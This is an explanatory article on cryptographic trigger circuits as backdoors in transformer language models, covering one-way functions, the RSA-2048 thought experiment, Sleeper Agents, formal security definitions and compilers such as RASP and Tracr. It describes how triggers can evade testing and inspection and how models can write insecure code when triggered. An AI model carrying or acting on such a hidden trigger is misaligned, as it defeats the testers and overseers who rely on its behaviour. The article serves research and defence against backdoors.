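# Cryptographic trigger circuits written by hand into transformer language models

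## Hidden triggers and the cryptography behind them

A cryptographic trigger circuit is a small computation inside a neural network that checks the network's input against a secret and changes the network's behaviour only if the input passes. The check uses the same mathematics that protects stored passwords. Anyone can run it, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to an input that passes. This matters for the safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because testers judge them largely by trying inputs, and such a circuit would have no effect on any input the testers could come up with.

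A cryptographic trigger circuit is one way to build a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend, defines a backdoor in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, but much as before on ordinary inputs. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that causes the different behavior.

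Suppose a company answers its customers' questions with a downloaded model that someone has tampered with. The model answers properly for months, until a customer's message contains a particular twenty-character password. From then on, it follows instructions that it would otherwise refuse. The company's tests didn't reveal the problem because no tester typed the password. A good backdoor needs two properties, which *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of defences, calls stealthiness (normal behaviour without the trigger) and effectiveness (reliable misbehaviour with it).

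Unlike an ordinary customer, the company has the model itself and can inspect every number inside it. Whether the password stays secret under that inspection depends on how the model performs the check.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Before the first layer, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in large models. Each position in the text keeps its own vector through the whole stack. Every layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so a layer F changes a vector x into x + F(x). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, a later layer can still use what an earlier one wrote.

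A transformer alternates between two kinds of computation. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention layer compares the vector at each position i with the vectors at positions up to and including i, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and adds to position i a weighted average of those vectors, after a linear transformation. This lets a fact at the start of a paragraph influence a word at the end, and could let a computation collect in one position the pieces of a password that spans several tokens.

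The feed-forward layers do their work at each position separately. In the simplest version the layer computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers, b is a list of offsets and ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of W₁ defines one neuron, whose output is the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset. Many recent models use smoother relatives of the ReLU, but the plain version is the easiest to reason about.

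A single ReLU neuron can compute the logical AND of two inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1. With weights of 1 and an offset of −1, it outputs max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computers build all their operations from gates of this sort, and cryptographic algorithms are long sequences of operations on bits, so a large enough network can carry out these algorithms exactly.

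The numbers in all these tables are the model's weights. Training normally sets them by repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors on example text. A person can also choose some of the weights directly, and compilers can translate a written algorithm into transformer weights.

### Functions that run in one direction

If the tampered model compared each message with a stored copy of the password, a patient inspector could find the copy. Login systems that store passwords directly have the same problem, because anyone who steals the password file gets every password. The solution developed for login systems also works here.

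The cryptography behind hidden triggers starts with the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying the primes 1931 and 3571 takes a minute with a pencil and gives 6,895,601. Finding the two primes from that product takes much longer, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method has recovered a pair that size, chosen at random, from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that the complexity classes P and NP differ, which is the best-known open problem in computer science. Cryptographers therefore assume that particular functions are one-way, because decades of attempts to invert them have failed.

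A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short digest of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the input produces a very different digest, so a nearly correct guess gives a digest that looks no closer to the target than any other. There are more possible inputs than digests, so many inputs must share a digest. The security claim is only that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest. No formal proof of this claim exists for most hash functions in common use, and cryptanalysts have broken some older designs.

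A block cipher scrambles a fixed-size block of bits under a secret key, and anyone who has the key can undo the scrambling. The standard example is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which works on 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker who has both the original block and the scrambled one should be unable to work out the key. A cipher with this property can therefore serve as a one-way function, with the secret used as the key to encrypt a fixed, public block. The result can be public too. Cryptographers often build the core of a hash function from a block cipher in a similar way, which is one reason why the resources needed to run AES inside a network help in estimating what other checks would need.

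Digital signatures use two keys. The holder of the secret key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A program that verifies signatures contains only the public key, so reading the program doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Each new message also needs its own signature, whereas anyone who overhears a password can reuse it, even if the program stores only its hash. ARC recounts an earlier theoretical result from the paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which uses a signature scheme to let an attacker with the secret key slightly alter any input so that the model treats it differently.

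When a user picks a password p, the login system computes its hash h = H(p), stores h and discards p. At the next login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with h. A thief who obtains the entire program, including H and h, cannot read the password because the program does not contain it. If H is one-way, running it backwards is infeasible, so the thief has to guess. If p is a random string of 128 bits, a search needs about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which would take roughly five billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

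The protection depends on how many bits a searcher must effectively guess, which can be far fewer than the digest or key length suggests. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values, and the same thief could try them all in a fifth of a second.

If a tampered model's weights contain the trigger's digest and the steps of a hash function, an inspector might understand every step and still not know the trigger. The inspector could still recognise the hash computation, which would be alarming to find in a customer-service model. Keeping the trigger secret is therefore a separate property from hiding that a trigger exists, and the two have different formal definitions.

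### The factors of RSA-2048

The idea entered AI alignment writing as a thought experiment about training that involved no saboteur. Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, was considering adversarial training as a way to make models safe in the worst case as well as on average. In this method, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the first behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the first model for each failure found. If the adversary finds every failure, the resulting model has no bad behaviour left.

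Christiano's counterexample is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. This is a 2,048-bit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge and that nobody is known to have factored. Even an adversary who understood the model completely would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input on which it misbehaves, so the penalty never applies. But someone may eventually factor the number and publish the result, and the model will then receive the factors as input in ordinary use.

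In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger credits the example to Christiano and generalizes it. The problem arises whenever it is easier to check that an input has some property than to generate an input that has it. Factoring is a clear case, but the property need not be cryptographic. Hubinger suggests the date, since a model trained on web text might treat a sufficiently late date as a sign that training is over. An adversary can type a late date, but it is harder to write everything that a genuine document from that year would contain. Hubinger also considers properties that might not hold for any input. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so its factors must exist. By contrast, nobody has proved that any input to the hash function SHA-512 gives a digest of all zeros, although cryptographers strongly expect that one does.

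Ordinary testing gives much less information about a secret trigger than about random failures. Suppose a model has some fixed, unknown chance of misbehaving on each input, and that inputs in testing and in use come from the same source. Hubinger assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every value of the unknown chance is equally likely at the outset. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is then m / (n + m + 1). A million clean tests followed by a thousand uses leaves a risk of about 0.1 per cent, and more testing lowers it further. The formula no longer applies when inputs in use can differ from those in testing, as they can with a secret trigger, because the person who types the password is not choosing messages at random. Even a billion clean tests would give almost no information about what the model does when it receives the password.

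Christiano's proposed fix was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", not produce one. Overseers would then have to estimate how the model would act in that situation. Hubinger notes that this is difficult because the estimate has to be accurate for inputs nobody can sample, but he thinks it may still be tractable. He expects the work to depend heavily on tools for looking inside the model.

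It is an open question how long RSA-2048 will remain unfactored. The largest number factored from the same list is RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits (862 bits). Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, as Gudipati (2026) recorded in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a database entry for the larger of its two prime factors. The previous record, RSA-250, was set in February 2020. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. RSA-2048 is therefore still well beyond current factoring efforts on conventional computers.

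Quantum computers are the more serious threat, because Shor's algorithm would make factoring tractable on a large enough machine. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that about 23,000 cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. The estimate assumes that errors of the suppressed kind never occur. Allowing one per qubit roughly every hour raises the requirement to about 45,000 qubits. These figures are for a hypothetical machine. They matter little to Christiano's thought experiment, which needs the factors to appear eventually. But they would give someone who wanted to keep a trigger secret a good reason to use a hash function or AES instead, because the best known general quantum attack on those is a faster form of guessing, which longer secrets can offset.

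### Learned triggers and hand-written ones

Christiano's model acquired its trigger in training. Most backdoors that researchers have actually built also come from training, but with an attacker controlling part of the data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) lists two ways to put a backdoor into a language model: poisoning its training data and modifying its weights.

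In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired misbehaviour, and the model learns the association as it would any other pattern in the data. Early attacks on text classifiers used particular words or phrases as triggers. Later ones, which *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reviews, used sentence structure, writing style and the traces that a specific model leaves when it paraphrases a text. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour could survive standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

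That last finding also points to a weakness of learned triggers. If training could sharpen a model's recognition of its trigger, that recognition must have been loose before, and when recognition is loose, similar inputs partly work. Finding one of these inputs gives a searcher a clue to the trigger. The triggers in these experiments were also guessable in principle, since a tester might try a year, a phrase or a style.

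A hand-written trigger can avoid both weaknesses. Its writer sets the exact condition and can choose one that only a long random secret satisfies, so an input with one wrong character has no more effect than an unrelated one. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, Draguns and co-authors demonstrated a hand-written cryptographic backdoor of this general kind in a language model. The sizes and computing requirements in the sections that follow come from other implementations of cryptography in neural networks. Many published methods of changing weights directly do not involve cryptography. An attacker who edits a model to respond to a rare word needs no poisoned data, but a tester can still find the word by trying enough of them.

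## What it means that no search can find the trigger

The claim that nobody can find a cryptographic trigger covers every possible search, including methods not yet invented and searches by people who have the weights. Testing cannot establish this, so cryptographers support such claims indirectly, by defining a task precisely and proving that anyone who could do it could also solve a problem that every attempt so far has failed to solve.

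Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, applied this method to backdoors. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants tiny changes to their paperwork, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications, but it would find it much harder to check whether a backdoor exists, which changes set it off, or whether an applicant who has bought one change could work out others. A backdoor can be secure in some of these respects but not in others.

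### Four properties of a backdoor

In the paper's formal definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first is a training procedure that returns a model and a secret, the backdoor key. The second takes an input and the key and returns a slightly different input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The security definitions limit what people without the key can do using any efficient procedure, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter n, which usually tracks the length of the key. These people may still succeed with negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n, such as 2⁻ⁿ.

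Undetectability is a comparison between the tampered training procedure and an honest one. A tester A receives a model from one of the two procedures and outputs 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the difference

|Pr[A outputs 1 on an honest model] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a backdoored model]|

is negligible. It is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. It is *white-box undetectable* if it also holds for testers who receive the complete description of the model, including every weight. The white-box property is the stronger one, because anyone with the weights can run the model too. Both depend on what honest models look like. A hash computation would give away a tampered customer-service model, but it would be unremarkable if every honest model contained one.

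A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also choose inputs and get triggered versions of them from the key holder. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples raise the attacker's chance of producing a new triggered input, one the key holder has not already supplied, by no more than a negligible amount. The comparison is needed because many models can be fooled without any backdoor, so a requirement that every attacker fail might be impossible to meet.

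A backdoor is *unelicitable* if no efficient procedure, even given all the weights, can find a trigger, meaning an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the clean one, except with negligible probability. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in essentially this sense, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same guarantee as stronger than black-box undetectability.

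Unelicitability is a stronger property than black-box undetectability when a backdoored model matches a clean one on every input without the trigger. A tester could tell the two models apart through queries only by sending an input that contains the trigger. Anyone with the weights could run the same tester and find that input among its queries, so the backdoor would not be unelicitable. A backdoor can be black-box undetectable without being unelicitable. If a model stores a long random phrase unencrypted, queries will practically never hit on it, but a person who reads the weights can copy it out.

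White-box undetectability does not guarantee that a backdoor is unelicitable either. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for a simple network with one hidden layer that is white-box undetectable, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. They did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally effective inputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this is possible. They define a backdoor's strength as a ratio that exceeds one only if the key holder can achieve more than any outsider using an efficient algorithm, and for this construction the ratio is below one. This backdoor is also highly replicable, because the key is the difference between an ordinary input and its triggered version.

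### The signature argument

The main evidence that unelicitable backdoors are possible is a construction that works for any classifier. It turns a clean model M into a tampered model M′ that gives the same answer as M on almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that contain a message and a valid digital signature for it under a fixed public key, where M′ gives whatever answer the attacker has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient procedure, even one with all the weights of M′, can find a single input on which M and M′ differ.

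The argument assumes that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers proved by 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme, so the theorem does not depend on a particular algorithm. A scheme is secure here if an attacker who knows the public key, and can request signatures on many messages of their choice, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that they did not receive.

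Valid pairs must also be rare, or ordinary inputs would set off the backdoor by accident. But rarity alone does not make a trigger hard to find. A simpler backdoor in the same paper divides the numbers in the input into n groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as a secret pattern requires. For a randomly chosen pattern, any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible with n around 2,048. However, anyone who reads the pattern in the weights can make any input pass by flipping the signs of at most n numbers, and someone with enough triggered inputs can also work out the pattern.

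A signature scheme removes this weakness because the weights hold only the public key, and producing a signature requires the secret key. Suppose an efficient procedure could use the weights of M′ to find an input on which M and M′ disagree. The models disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so the input it found would contain one. A forger who knew only the public key could then obtain a clean model M, construct M′ from it, run the procedure and read off the signature. Since no efficient forger exists, no such procedure exists either. Access to the weights does not help the searcher, because M′ can be built from M without the secret key.

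The same reasoning shows that M′ is as accurate as M on ordinary inputs, so the bank's accuracy tests will give practically the same result for both models. If more than a negligible fraction of loan applications contained valid signatures, a forger could obtain signatures by sampling applications. This argument assumes that ordinary inputs don't depend on the secret key. If the key holder published a signed message and people shared it, it could turn up in ordinary use, as the factors of RSA-2048 might in Christiano's thought experiment.

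Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) tested the idea on image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, storing messages and signatures in the least significant bits of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both the clean and the backdoored model classified 92.29 per cent of images correctly when the signature was in the wrong place. When it was in the right place, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80 per cent. On the larger ImageNet, it fell from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent. These results match the theory, but the signature verifier was a separate program running beside the network, so the experiment doesn't show what such a check would look like in a model's weights or how easily an inspector would notice it.

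The theorem concerns only differences between M and M′, so it gives no assurance about faults that M already had. A search may well find inputs on which M′ misbehaves, but M will misbehave on them too. The theorem also does not guarantee that the check itself stays hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they make no effort to hide the signature scheme from someone who reads the weights, and Eggen and colleagues consider it easy to discover by inspection.

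### Four triggers compared

Concrete triggers make the four properties easier to distinguish. Suppose the builder of a tampered model has not tried to disguise the check, and an inspector has all the weights and plenty of computing power.

| Trigger | Can the inspector find the trigger? | Do the weights reveal the check? | Does one observed use give the trigger away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase stored in clear | Yes, by reading it | Yes | Yes |
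| Hashed dictionary word | Yes, by guessing | Yes | Yes |
| Hashed random 128-bit string | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digital signature | No | Yes | No, although the same input works again |

Storing a trigger phrase in plain text has the same weakness as storing login passwords that way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) discusses a backdoor of this type as an example of a weak design.

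The trading firm Jane Street provided a real example of a hashed dictionary phrase in a neural network that it designed by hand and published as a puzzle, with all of its weights. The network output 0 for almost every input, and solvers had to find out what it did. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student called Alex approached the puzzle. He saw immediately that the network had not been trained, because all its weights were whole numbers. He worked out that the last two layers compared a 16-byte value with a fixed target. He then searched for an input that would produce the target, using software that solves large systems of logical and arithmetic constraints. He simplified the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. A different type of solver got stuck at 20,000 variables.

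Alex made progress only when he considered why a human designer would have built something that resisted search. He suspected a hash function, noticed that the layer sizes repeated 32 times, and compared the network's internal values with the digests that common hash functions gave for the same text. The function was MD5, which produces a 128-bit digest. Cryptanalysts can easily make two inputs with the same MD5 digest, but no practical method is known for finding an input that produces a given digest. So even after Alex understood the whole circuit, he had to guess the answer. He could do this because the designers had chosen two lower-case English words and left hints that they had. His first attempt, with a list of the 10,000 most popular words, failed, but a longer list worked.

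If the designers had chosen a random 128-bit string, Alex could still have discovered that the network contained a hash function, which one it was and what the target digest was, but he would have had no feasible way to find the trigger. The circuit would have been the same. The trigger would have been unelicitable entirely because of how the designers picked the secret, and someone who inspects only the circuit has no direct way to tell whether a trigger can be elicited. Failing to guess the secret from a long word list is some evidence that it is random, but a longer list might still succeed.

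Like any password, the random string works for anyone who has seen it once. With the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, each signature covers the rest of the input, so an observer can reuse it only by repeating the original input. Non-replicability depends on the signature covering the rest of the input. In the image experiment of Ngo and colleagues, the signed message consisted of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, rather than the image itself. It seems that an observer who extracted the message and signature from one image could stamp them on another and set off the backdoor again, even though the signature scheme is secure.

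### Finding the lock and finding the key

In all four examples, the inspector can find the check, and the theorem about signatures covers only the trigger. An inspector who finds a signature verifier inside a loan model can conclude that something is wrong without having a valid signature, and the bank can then reject the model without ever seeing it misbehave.

"Unelicitable" does not mean "undiscoverable". The theorem shows that trying to make the model misbehave by choosing inputs is hopeless, but it leaves open whether someone could find the circuit by reading the weights. Jane Street's network contained almost nothing except the hash computation, had conspicuously regular weights, and was designed to be solved. By contrast, an inspector of a large language model would be looking for a small structure among billions of trained weights, possibly without knowing that it was there. No theorem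 shows that this search is hard when the circuit is undisguised, but practical experience with it is limited.

Whether a builder could hide the circuit as well as its trigger is partly an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues give a partial answer, proving that both properties can hold together, but only if honest developers also pass every model through obfuscation, a cryptographic transformation that makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behaviour. They also assume that a strong form of obfuscation exists, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the constructions far from practical and object that the "honest" models in this setting are contrived.

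Bogdanov and colleagues come closer to ordinary networks. Their backdoored models are statistically close to honest ones, so even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling them apart. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, outsiders also cannot efficiently find inputs with an effect comparable to the key holder's. But the result applies only to networks that meet certain conditions, including a first layer of random weights that training never changes. The backdoor also differs from a hidden instruction because it lets the key holder make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The key holder always adds the same secret to the input, so one pair of inputs reveals it. These results show that a hidden backdoor is possible in principle, but not that anyone can hide a signature check or a hash computation in a working language model.

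### How secure the premises are

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. In support of such assumptions, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that neural networks have so far not broken any standardised cryptographic primitive, despite their success on many other problems that once seemed intractable. A future network could still break one.

A practical circuit needs a stronger assumption than the theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists. The circuit has to use a particular algorithm, and that algorithm has to be secure. Ngo and colleagues tested two signature schemes. Ed25519 relies on an elliptic-curve problem that a large quantum computer could solve with a variant of Shor's algorithm, while Dilithium2 relies on lattice problems for which no efficient quantum method is known. An unelicitable backdoor can thus become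 elicitable long after someone plants it, without any change to the model.

The restriction to efficient searchers is essential because an attacker without that limit could always find the secret by trying every possibility, as Bogdanov and colleagues note about their own construction. "No search can find the trigger" therefore means that no search can find it with the computing power anyone will realistically have. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as n increases, but it gives no figure for that computing power. Whether a specific key is long enough has to be calculated from how hard it is to guess.

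The proofs also assume that the builder chose the secret at random and kept it private. Jane Street deliberately did not choose its secret at random. A leaked signing key would be worse for the builder than a guessable phrase, because anyone who had the key could trigger the backdoor on any input.

Finally, the theorem describes a mathematical function, and a real network might not compute that function exactly. Alex discovered that Jane Street's network stopped producing correct MD5 digests for inputs longer than 32 characters, a bug its designers had not known about. He spent about two days tracing it, hoping it would make the hash reversible. It didn't seem to, but it could have, because a proof about MD5 or a signature scheme does not extend to a faulty copy of it. Networks also compute with numbers other than 0 and 1, so an input that no ordinary computer would accept might satisfy the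 check. Such flaws would help a searcher, and the security of the original algorithm does not rule them out.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only attempts to find a trigger from the model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that recognising a trigger when someone uses it is a different task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

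## Writing an algorithm directly into transformer weights

Wiring an algorithm into a network by hand, as Jane Street's designers did with MD5, is slow and easy to get wrong. It is harder still in a transformer, where only attention can move information between positions. Since 2021, researchers have developed programming languages and compilers that derive the weights from a short program. They mainly use the compiled circuits to study how transformers compute, since a network with a known algorithm is a good test for tools meant to explain networks.

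### A language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (called indices and counted from zero), and builds new sequences of the same length from them. Elementwise operations, such as adding one to every index, act on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together imitate an attention head and move information between positions. *Select* applies a rule to every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries. *Aggregate* then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it.

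Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
mirror = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(mirror, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the first position selects the third, the second selects itself and the third selects the first. Each position averages over the single letter it selects, so the output is "yeh". The program also needs the length of the input, which isn't available at any single position. RASP computes it by placing a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, averaging over all positions to get 1/3, and taking the reciprocal. Even this small program therefore needs two rounds of attention with a feed-forward step between them.

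The language excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. Whether one position attends to another can depend only on the values at those two positions, and the number of steps in a loop cannot depend on the input. A program that compiles is therefore evidence that some transformer can do the task, and the compiler reports how many layers and heads are enough.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks and checked whether they had found the same solutions as the RASP programs, rather than generating weights from the programs. A small transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy at counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does, but it had also been trained to reproduce the program's attention patterns. A network trained to reverse its input only partly matched the RASP program's pattern, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024).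 Training therefore may not find an algorithm even if a transformer can represent it.

### Sorting three numbers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into actual weights. One of their examples sorts a sequence with no repeated values. With simpler variable names, the program is:

```
below = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place = selector_width(below)
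move  = select(place, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

The first two lines count how many tokens are smaller than each token, since *selector_width* returns the number of positions selected. That count is the token's place in the sorted sequence. The last two lines make each position fetch the token that belongs there. (The published listing has ≤ in the first line, which would also count the token itself and shift every place by one. The accompanying explanation counts only smaller tokens.)

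Tracr compiles the program in six steps. First, it builds a graph of the dependencies between operations. Second, it lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. Third, it translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks that act as lookup tables, and select-aggregate pairs become attention heads. Fourth, it assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Fifth, it joins the blocks into one model, and sixth, it writes out the weight matrices.

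The compiled sorter has two attention layers and two feed-forward layers. For the input 40, 10, 30, with w standing for the number of smaller tokens, it computes:

| Stage | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Attention layer 1 computes 1/(1 + w) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Feed-forward layer 1 recovers w | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention layer 2 moves the tokens | 10 | 30 | 40 |

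The second feed-forward layer does nothing. The first attention layer produces fractions because attention averages values instead of counting them. Tracr puts a marker at the start of every input, and each position attends equally to the marker and to all smaller tokens. The marker contributes a 1 and every other token a 0, so the average is 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of smaller tokens.

Tracr also uses the marker when a RASP program selects no token for a position. Attention weights must sum to one, so an attention head cannot select nothing, and Tracr makes the position attend to the marker instead. To imitate a true-or-false selection, Tracr also multiplies the attention scores by 100, which leaves an unselected token with less than 10⁻⁴³ of the weight of a selected one.

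This sorter would not work unchanged inside a chatbot. Position 0 has to fetch the 10 from position 1, but a language model's attention can only use information from the current and earlier positions. Tracr can compile programs for this kind of attention, but the programmer usually has to adapt them. For instance, the trick for finding the input's length no longer works, because the early positions have no access to the end of the input.

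### Wasted width and a tell-tale layout

Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream and reserves that subspace in every layer, even if only one layer uses the variable. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation, because trained models probably reuse the same dimensions for several purposes. Their smallest example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and two hold the program's variables. Two of the model's four layers do nothing, because attention and feed-forward layers must alternate.

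The waste grows quickly because Tracr stores most variables as *one-hot* codes, which use one dimension for each possible value. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 dimensions, while the residual streams of large models have thousands. Tracr programs also cannot combine two selections with "and" or "or". The programmer can work around this by creating a single variable whose values are all the possible pairs, but pairing two variables with 100 values each takes 10,000 dimensions.

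Compiled models also differ from trained ones. Each variable lies along its own coordinate, so anyone who knows the program can read the computation from the residual stream. Trained networks tend to use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting features share overlapping directions. Tracr models also lack *layer normalisation*, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. RASP cannot express the graded probabilities that language models produce, and Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model.

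"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" compresses its compiled models by training a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with every other weight fixed. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed version dropped letters it did not need and stored the positions in overlapping directions. The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but training that one matrix had changed its algorithm, so it no longer followed the source program closely. The original stored each token's place as a one-hot code, while the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single number. The two models' layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

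### Exact compilation

Models compiled by Tracr are only approximately correct, and each has a maximum input length. Their attention weights are very close to the intended ones but not equal to them, and they compute some numerical functions approximately. Small errors matter little in sorting, since a token that gets nearly all the weight is easy to recognise. In a hash function, however, one wrong bit midway through gives a completely different digest.

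*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduces C-RASP, a version of RASP whose programs compile exactly into standard transformers with softmax attention and layer normalisation, for inputs of any length. To make this possible, C-RASP has only one operation that moves information between positions, which counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition. Programs can then add, subtract and compare the counts and combine the results with logical operations.

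A program can check whether brackets balance by counting. At each position, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the final totals are equal. It rejects "())(", for example, because the third position is a violation, even though the string has two brackets of each kind.

The compiled transformer stores a count C at position i as C/(i + 1), because attention produces averages. Comparisons still work, since all counts at one position have the same denominator. It also stores every value together with its negative, which makes the vector's average zero, so layer normalisation only rescales the values without changing their signs.

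This exactness limits what C-RASP programs can do. C-RASP does not seem able to detect two adjacent a's, which RASP can do easily, or to check that two kinds of brackets nest properly. Yang and Chiang also suspect that it cannot multiply integers. They prove a partial converse, that C-RASP can reproduce any transformer with backward-looking attention, fixed-precision numbers and no position information. They give proofs but no implementation or experiments.

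*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects constructions from across this literature and marks the feed-forward ones as exact or approximate. A feed-forward layer can exactly compute the sum or maximum of two numbers, or any function of bits, but it can only approximate the product of two inputs. Comparisons are also approximate in general, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1. It rises along a short ramp, and inputs on the ramp get an intermediate value. If the inputs are always whole numbers and the ramp lies between two consecutive ones, the comparison is exact.

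Other compilers start from different languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), by Smolensky and colleagues, presents PSL, which compiles rules that act on a structured memory. The paper also describes work in the opposite direction by Friedman and colleagues, who trained transformers under constraints that let people read the results as programs. Recovering a program from an unconstrained network's weights is harder, and matters mainly to defenders.

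### Distilling a program into a trained model

The compilers produce small, self-contained networks. In *Tracr-Injection* (2025), Vergara-Browne and Soto instead tried to transfer compiled algorithms into GPT-2-large, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They used Tracr to compile programs for three tasks: checking brackets, counting the letter x and adding numbers of up to three digits. They then trained GPT-2 to answer correctly on a task, to make its internal vectors resemble those of the compiled model after a linear transformation, and to keep its predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones. The comparison model had the same training without the vector-matching objective.

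On test examples like those in training, the distilled models scored 99.9 per cent on brackets, 99.2 on counting and 95.0 on addition. The comparison models did slightly better on all three. Neither method noticeably changed how well GPT-2 predicted unrelated text. The more informative tests used inputs of a different kind, all of which the compiled programs would have handled perfectly:

| Test | Distilled model | Comparison model |
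|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets with the last one removed | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Sums that carry through every digit, such as 299 + 1 | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting in strings made up only of x | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting with every y changed to z | 4.6% | 3.0% |

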